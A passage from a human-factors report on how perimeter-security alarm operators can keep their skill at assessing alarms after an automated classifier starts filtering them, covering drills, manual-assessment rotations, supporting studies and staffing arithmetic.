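share lost = (0.25 + 0.08 × months between drills) / 1.49

| Time between drills | Share of the gain lost before the next drill |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 22% |
| 3 months | 33% |
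| 6 months | 49% |
| 12 months | 81% |

By these figures, moving from yearly to quarterly drills helps far more than moving from quarterly to monthly drills, and costs less. However, the equation describes an average for skills that involve movement, and a half-hour drill may not fully restore an operator's skill. A site should therefore start with a drill every three months and adjust the interval once it has its own test results.

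Operators also need to find out whether they were right. The discussion after a tactical drill gives them feedback on the whole response, but by then an operator who hesitated for ten seconds over a blurred shape may not remember what made it confusing. The hip-fracture training described earlier avoided this problem by giving the answer after every X-ray. A site can do the same with recorded alarms if it knows what caused them.

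### A drill for alarm assessment

The following drill combines these findings with some guesses. A drill with 20 events takes about half an hour if operators average 45 seconds judging each event and 45 seconds on the feedback.

1. **Collect events with known causes.** The site saves the video, sensor data, weather and neighboring alarms for each event. The hostile ones come from staged crossings. The harmless ones come from past alarms whose cause someone has confirmed, not merely logged.
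2. **Mix them.** Each session includes weather, animals, failing sensors and intrusions, in random order. Some events consist of several alarms, so that operators have to judge whether these form a path. The number of intrusions changes from session to session, so operators can't work out how many are left.
3. **Hold some back.** The trainers keep a few kinds of event for later sessions. Every drill then contains something the operators have not seen before.
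4. **Hide the classifier's output.** The operator sees what the cameras and sensors recorded, without a label or confidence score.
5. **Ask for a decision and reasons.** Within a time limit, the operator names the cause, says whether to send officers, and gives the one or two clues that settled it.
6. **Give the answer immediately.** The trainer reveals the cause and points out the clues that mattered. The operator also learns what the classifier made of the event, including whether it would have suppressed the alarm.
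7. **Return to the mistakes.** Events that the operator misjudged come back in the next session, along with others of the same kind.

Asking operators to explain their assessments exposes lucky guesses. An operator who attributes an alarm to an animal because "it's always deer on that side" may be right, but would give the same answer if a person had triggered it. Showing operators the classifier's result after they answer lets them see its real mistakes, which should help them judge how far to trust it.

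The illustrative site may already have plenty of material, since its weekly tests in each of 30 zones stage about 1,560 crossings a year that it could record. It would have to ask its testers to vary what they do, or operators would learn to recognize the testers. It would also have to guard the recordings, because those that show the classifier's mistakes would help an attacker. The appendix already requires plants to protect information about the weaknesses they find in drills.

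The drill gives operators the answers as they go, so its scores are a poor measure of how much skill they have kept. To measure that, the site needs a separate unaided test with different recordings.

Nobody appears to have tested this drill as a whole on alarm station operators. The support for its parts varies a good deal:

| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Varied, unpredictable events | Tested on 20 pilots, soon after practice |
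| Hands-on practice | Tested on engineering students, one week later |
| Mix of harmless and hostile events | Tested on medical students reading X-rays; the mix changed how readily they called an image abnormal |
| Answer after every event | Used in training people to read X-rays and mammograms, but not compared here with later feedback |
| Own decision before seeing the AI's | Tested on a writing task |
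| Drill every three months | Calculated from average rates of skill loss |
| Time limit, stated reasons, events held back | Inference |

A drill full of intrusions could make operators too quick to call events hostile, much as the medical students who practiced mostly on abnormal X-rays raised more false concerns. Including plenty of rain and foliage alarms should reduce this risk and would also replace some of the practice operators lost when the filter began handling these alarms.

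### Tabletop, simulator, fence or full exercise?

The drill above needs a console that can replay recordings, in effect a simple simulator. A site could instead discuss cases around a table, have someone walk up to the fence while an operator watches, or include assessment in a full exercise. The ratings below are judgments, except for the NRC's view that full-scale exercises take the most resources.

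| Format | What it mainly trains | Cost | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop review | Reasoning about causes, sharing information | Low | Low: no console and little time pressure |
| Simulator with recorded events | Recognizing causes, using playback, deciding quickly | Moderate to set up, then low | High for images and sensor data, low for stress |
| Staged walk-through | Recognizing people on the site's own cameras, steering a camera | Moderate | High, but with few events and little variety |
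| Full exercise | Following an attack, communicating, directing officers | Highest | High for the response, low for doubtful alarms |

The simulator gives operators by far the most assessment practice per hour. In a half-hour session, an operator makes 20 decisions and learns the correct answer to each, so four sessions a year provide 80 decisions. A full exercise may occupy much of the security force for a single attack, in which the operator judges only a few alarms.

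A tabletop review is cheap and may suit experienced operators, who can compare the clues they rely on. Sandia's two experts, for example, disagreed about which information mattered most. But like other refreshers without hands-on work, a tabletop review would be a poor substitute for practice at a console.

Walk-throughs are most useful for making new recordings, especially after the site moves a camera or when the seasons change. Sites could also insert synthetic events into live shifts. Operators would then get no warning of the drill, but the events could distract them from real alarms.

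Both alarm stations need an operator on duty during a drill, wherever it takes place, so the site has to schedule the drill outside the operator's shift or bring in a relief operator.

Full exercises could also test assessment if they didn't start with an obvious attack. The controllers could instead play the operator recorded rain and animal alarms, with the first sign of the intruders mixed in. The guards would know about the exercise, for safety, and a second operator would watch the real alarms. The operator being tested would have to spot the intrusion before anyone responded to it.

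## Would regular turns of manual assessment work, and what would they cost?

Drills give operators half an hour of practice every few months. A site could add a manual-assessment rotation, a schedule under which operators, instead of the classifier, regularly assess some ordinary alarms. A rotation needs less preparation than a drill because nobody has to stage the alarms. But nearly all of the alarms will be harmless, and some kinds of rotation would leave part of the site without the classifier's filtering.

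### Ten minutes back at the gauges

To support such turns, researchers usually cite a flight simulation experiment. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges. The automation sometimes missed a malfunction, which the participants were supposed to catch.

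Participants worked for three 30-minute sessions. Everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then handed them back to the automation. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. A control group left the gauges to the automation throughout. All the groups missed most of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual turn, the first two groups caught significantly more failures than the control group.

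*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a US Navy report, includes two papers that give figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The 18 participants, none of them pilots, caught about 35% of failures before the manual turn. In the ten minutes after it, the groups that had a manual turn caught an average of 60%, while the control group caught roughly 30%. The advantage then shrank. In a follow-up, people took over twice, and their detection improved after each turn. Experienced pilots also benefited from a manual turn, though they had missed fewer failures to begin with.

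These gains almost certainly came from renewed attention. In a related experiment in Morrison's report, people caught more than 75% of malfunctions when they watched the gauges themselves, but only about 32% when they were backing up the automation. The drop appeared after about 20 minutes, far too soon for them to have forgotten how to read a gauge. A manual turn of this kind would narrow the gap between the unaided test and the sudden takeover described earlier (*U* − *T*), but these results don't show that it would prevent lost skill (*B* − *U*).

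Extra attention would also help less with an upstream filter than it did in the simulator, because the filter hides alarms from operators. In the simulator, people could see every gauge even while the automation monitored it. Extra attention could help more with a sorting display, where a wrongly labelled alarm is still on the screen.

A site also could not simply copy the ten-minute turn. The illustrative site has 60 alarms a day without a filter, or 2.5 an hour. If they arrive at random, about two in three ten-minute turns would contain no alarm.

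### What later research adds

Shorter turns may not have a lasting effect even on attention. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested repeated five-minute turns, separated by about 20 minutes of automation, on 54 students. They caught more malfunctions, and caught them faster, while working by hand, but the improvement did not last once the automation took over again. Each combination of conditions had only nine students, so Jones could have missed a small effect.

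In adaptive automation, a system shifts work between people and machines as conditions change. A review for the NRC found only one specific test of whether such shifts help people manage automation failures, the 1996 experiment, and called the support "quite limited." In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies of adaptive automation and found that it improved the handling of failures and related measures by about 0.30 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55).

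None of those 35 studies measured long-term skill retention. Two tested people on manual work afterwards. One found no difference between people who had used adaptive automation and those who had used ordinary automation, while the other suggested a slight decline. The research therefore doesn't show whether a rotation would slow the loss of skill over months.

A site should probably start manual turns at a planned, quiet time and let them run for a while. In another of the experiments in Morrison's report, 24 people changed between manual and automated work every ten minutes and did no worse when they returned to manual control. But in an experiment where tasks could change hands every few minutes, preliminary results showed worse performance with more switches. The NRC's review also describes an experiment in which switching hurt performance when people were already busy.

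Giving everyone a turn also seems better than reserving turns for operators who score badly. The two methods worked about equally well in the 1996 experiment, but Johnson found that automation triggered by poor performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits, and warns that people can experience it as a correction.

### Does watching count as practice?

A site would have little need for manual turns if operators could keep their skill by watching a colleague or the classifier assess alarms. Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots who carefully followed what the flight computer was doing kept more of their navigation skill, but they had not tested this.

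Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007) tested a more structured kind of watching in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*. They trained 192 people for about 17 hours to command a simulated naval fleet, then gave them an eight-week break from it. During the break, 60 had to come in each week to watch a video of about ten minutes, which showed someone playing badly, explained the mistake and then showed how to play well. Another 76 could choose to watch the same videos online, and the rest had no videos.

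After the break, people who had watched the videos did no better on the mission they had practiced and relearned the skill no faster. But they did better, by 0.38 standard deviations, on a harder mission that was new to everyone. Watching explained examples may therefore help people handle unfamiliar situations, which is what a site most needs from its operators.

Both results need some caution. Trainees whose lessons had been spread over two weeks showed no loss of skill after the break, so the videos had little forgetting to prevent. Only 22 of the 76 people with optional access watched any videos, and they were more confident and keener to learn than those who did not. Arthur and colleagues counted these 22 among the watchers when they calculated the 0.38, so some of the benefit may have come from motivation.

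An operator who sees "rain" appear beside an alarm gets much less instruction than these trainees did, because nobody explains which clues point to rain or shows what a mistake would look like. A site shouldn't count seeing these labels as practice. If it makes explained recordings, it will have to schedule time for operators to watch them, because most people didn't watch such recordings when they were free to choose.

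### Hand flying on ordinary flights

In a similar rotation, airline pilots switch off some of the automation on ordinary flights to keep their skills. In 2013, a working group of authorities, industry and researchers recommended that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) update its guidance on automation training and procedures. Werfelman (2022) reported in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* that the FAA's draft guidance suggested more opportunities for manual flying.

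The final version, *Flightpath Management* (2022), advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for pilots to fly by hand in normal service. It also recommends that every pilot be fully able to fly the aircraft manually and that, while one pilot controls the flight path, the other always be ready to intervene. The FAA lists the guidance as active, but it is not binding, and each airline chooses the opportunities.

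Whether hand flying works as practice probably depends on which aids the pilot turns off. Of the 30 airline pilots Gillen tested, 80% strongly agreed that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, and more than three-quarters agreed, at least somewhat, that they often practiced basic instrument skills. Yet their average scores fell below the certificate standard on all five maneuvers. Gillen points out that they may have used other aids, such as the flight director's cues, while flying by hand, whereas the test allowed only basic instruments.

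Gillen's pilots flew before the 2013 recommendations, so their scores are not evidence of whether the FAA's advice has worked. Ebbatson found that pilots with more recent manual approaches held their speed more steadily, which is some reason to expect a benefit.

A manual turn is useful only if it hides the classifier's label from the operator. Clearing an alarm by hand with the label in view is like flying with the flight director, because the operator carries out the steps but the classifier has already assessed the alarm.

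### Four kinds of rotation

A site could turn the filter off for one zone or one shift. On the illustrative site, a single zone would produce two alarms a day and the whole perimeter about 30 per 12-hour shift. Assessing those 30 alarms at 45 seconds each would take less than 25 minutes. Operators would see the full range of harmless alarms live, with the weather and the rest of the site in view.

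Those figures hold only if the sensors are no more sensitive than they were before the site installed the filter. If the site has since raised their sensitivity, as Deliberate Motion Analytics allows, the operator could face far more alarms. In Sandia's drone tests, one radar alone produced 509 nuisance alarms a day, which would take more than six hours to assess. The site might have to reduce the sensitivity during manual turns and accept weaker detection. It would also have to keep the schedule secret and check that its security plan allows it to run without the filter.

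The second option is to let operators judge each alarm before they see the classifier's label. They then get practice on every alarm the console displays and can compare their answer with the label, though the label may be wrong. This suits a sorting display and would also suit the doubtful cases in the three-way split that Galiardi and colleagues proposed. It helps little with an upstream filter, because operators already know that the software has classified any alarm on the screen as a likely intrusion.

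Hiding labels could delay the response to an intruder. If a site avoided the delay by showing "intrusion" labels at once and hiding only the others, operators would soon learn that a hidden label means "probably harmless." Hiding every label for the same short time, perhaps ten seconds, keeps the delay short without giving operators that clue. An operator who recognizes an intruder before the label appears can still send officers immediately.

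Operators could instead review recordings of alarms that the filter suppressed earlier. The site can choose what they practice on, such as last month's storm, and schedule the review for a quiet afternoon, so an intruder's alarm doesn't have to wait while they assess alarms caused by rain. The review may also uncover an intrusion that the filter missed, though hours or days too late to stop it. However, operators get no practice with live cameras or real time pressure. Often nobody knows what caused an alarm, so two operators could judge each recording separately and discuss any disagreements. The site should also include some recordings of staged crossings, because otherwise the right answer will almost always be "harmless".

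Finally, operators could assess every alarm by hand while the classifier runs in the background and alerts them only if they dismiss an alarm it classified as an intrusion. Operators would get the same practice as with the filter off, and have the same problem with oversensitive sensors, but the classifier can catch some of their mistakes.

The arithmetic favors this backup arrangement. Suppose that the operator recognizes a share *o* of intrusions and the classifier a share *c*, and that their mistakes are independent. With an upstream filter, both have to be right, while with a silent backup it is enough if either is:

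- upstream filter: share caught = *o* × *c*
- silent backup: share caught = 1 − (1 − *o*)(1 − *c*)

If *o* is 90% and *c* is 95%, the filter arrangement catches 85.5% of intrusions and the backup arrangement catches 99.5%. If the operator's share falls to 70%, the backup arrangement still catches 98.5%.

These figures are illustrative and too favorable to the backup. They assume the operator always accepts a correct alert. The operator and the classifier are also likely to miss some of the same unusual intrusions, so their mistakes won't be independent. Operators who know about the backup may take less care, as the Polish doctors may have done. The site can check for this by recording each operator's first answer before any alert.

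The table summarizes how the four compare. The ratings are judgments based on the illustrative site.

| Rotation | Practice gained | Added workload | Risk of missing an intrusion | Fit with the duty to assess all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone or shift without the filter | Full range of live harmless alarms, little feedback | 2 alarms a day per zone, or 30 per shift; far more in storms | Depends on the operator alone | Good: a person assesses every alarm |
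| Judging before seeing the label | Every alarm on the display, with quick feedback | A few seconds per alarm | Little added if the delay is short | Good with a sorting display, unclear with a filter |
| Later review of suppressed recordings | Whatever the site selects, including storms | About 15 minutes for 20 alarms, away from the console | None added | Poor on its own: too late to start a response |
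| Manual work with a silent backup | Same as without the filter | Same, plus about 3 alerts a day | Lowest | Good: a person assesses every alarm |

The choice is easy at a site with a sorting display, because hiding the labels for a few seconds has almost no downside. At a site with an upstream filter, later review is the safest way to begin. Occasional shifts with a silent backup could then add live practice, if the sensors don't produce more alarms than one person can handle.

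### A schedule for 12 operators

Suppose the illustrative site has 12 operators and wants each to assess 20 alarms manually a month, or 240 in total. At 60 alarms a day, the site has 1,800 alarms in a 30-day month, so the rotation would use about 13% of them.

| Item | Monthly figure |
|---|---|
| Manual assessments per operator | 20 |
| Events needed for 12 operators | 240 |
| Alarms available | 1,800 |
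| Share used | 13% |
| Assessment time per operator, at 45 seconds each | 15 minutes |
| Assessment time for all 12 | 3 hours |

If discussing the answers takes as long as giving them, the total is six hours a month for the whole team. The site would also need someone to choose the recordings and someone to cover the console during reviews. The site could have two operators judge each event separately, which would halve the number of events needed and show where the operators disagree.

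Live turns would use more alarms. An unfiltered shift brings 30 alarms on average, so one a month would give each operator more than enough. But if only one operator practices per shift, the site would have to run 12 of its 60 monthly shifts (20%) unfiltered.

Twenty is a round number that a site could probably manage, but the research does not establish it as the right one. Each operator saw about 450 alarms a month before the filter and now sees 22 or 23. Twenty more would nearly double the operator's remaining practice, but the total would still be less than a tenth of what it was. Operators might learn more from twenty well-chosen alarms with feedback than from hundreds of routine ones, but that is not a safe assumption. The site can raise or lower the number as results from its unaided tests come in.

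Choosing the alarms at random would waste much of the time spent on manual assessment. If half the site's alarms come from faulty sensors, a third from weather and foliage and a sixth from animals, a typical batch of 20 would contain about ten sensor faults, seven alarms from weather and foliage and three from animals. A kind of alarm that makes up 1% of the total would appear in fewer than one batch in five. The site should therefore pick more of the rare and confusing alarms, and fewer that any operator could identify at a glance.

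Single alarms also give operators no practice in judging whether several alarms form a path. Operators need whole episodes for that, such as all the alarms from a rain shower, in order. A light shower that sets off 100 alarms would use up five months of an operator's allowance if each alarm counted separately, so the site should count an episode as one exercise and set aside extra time for it. Operators would still need drills with staged intrusions, because the site's own alarms will almost never come from a real intruder.
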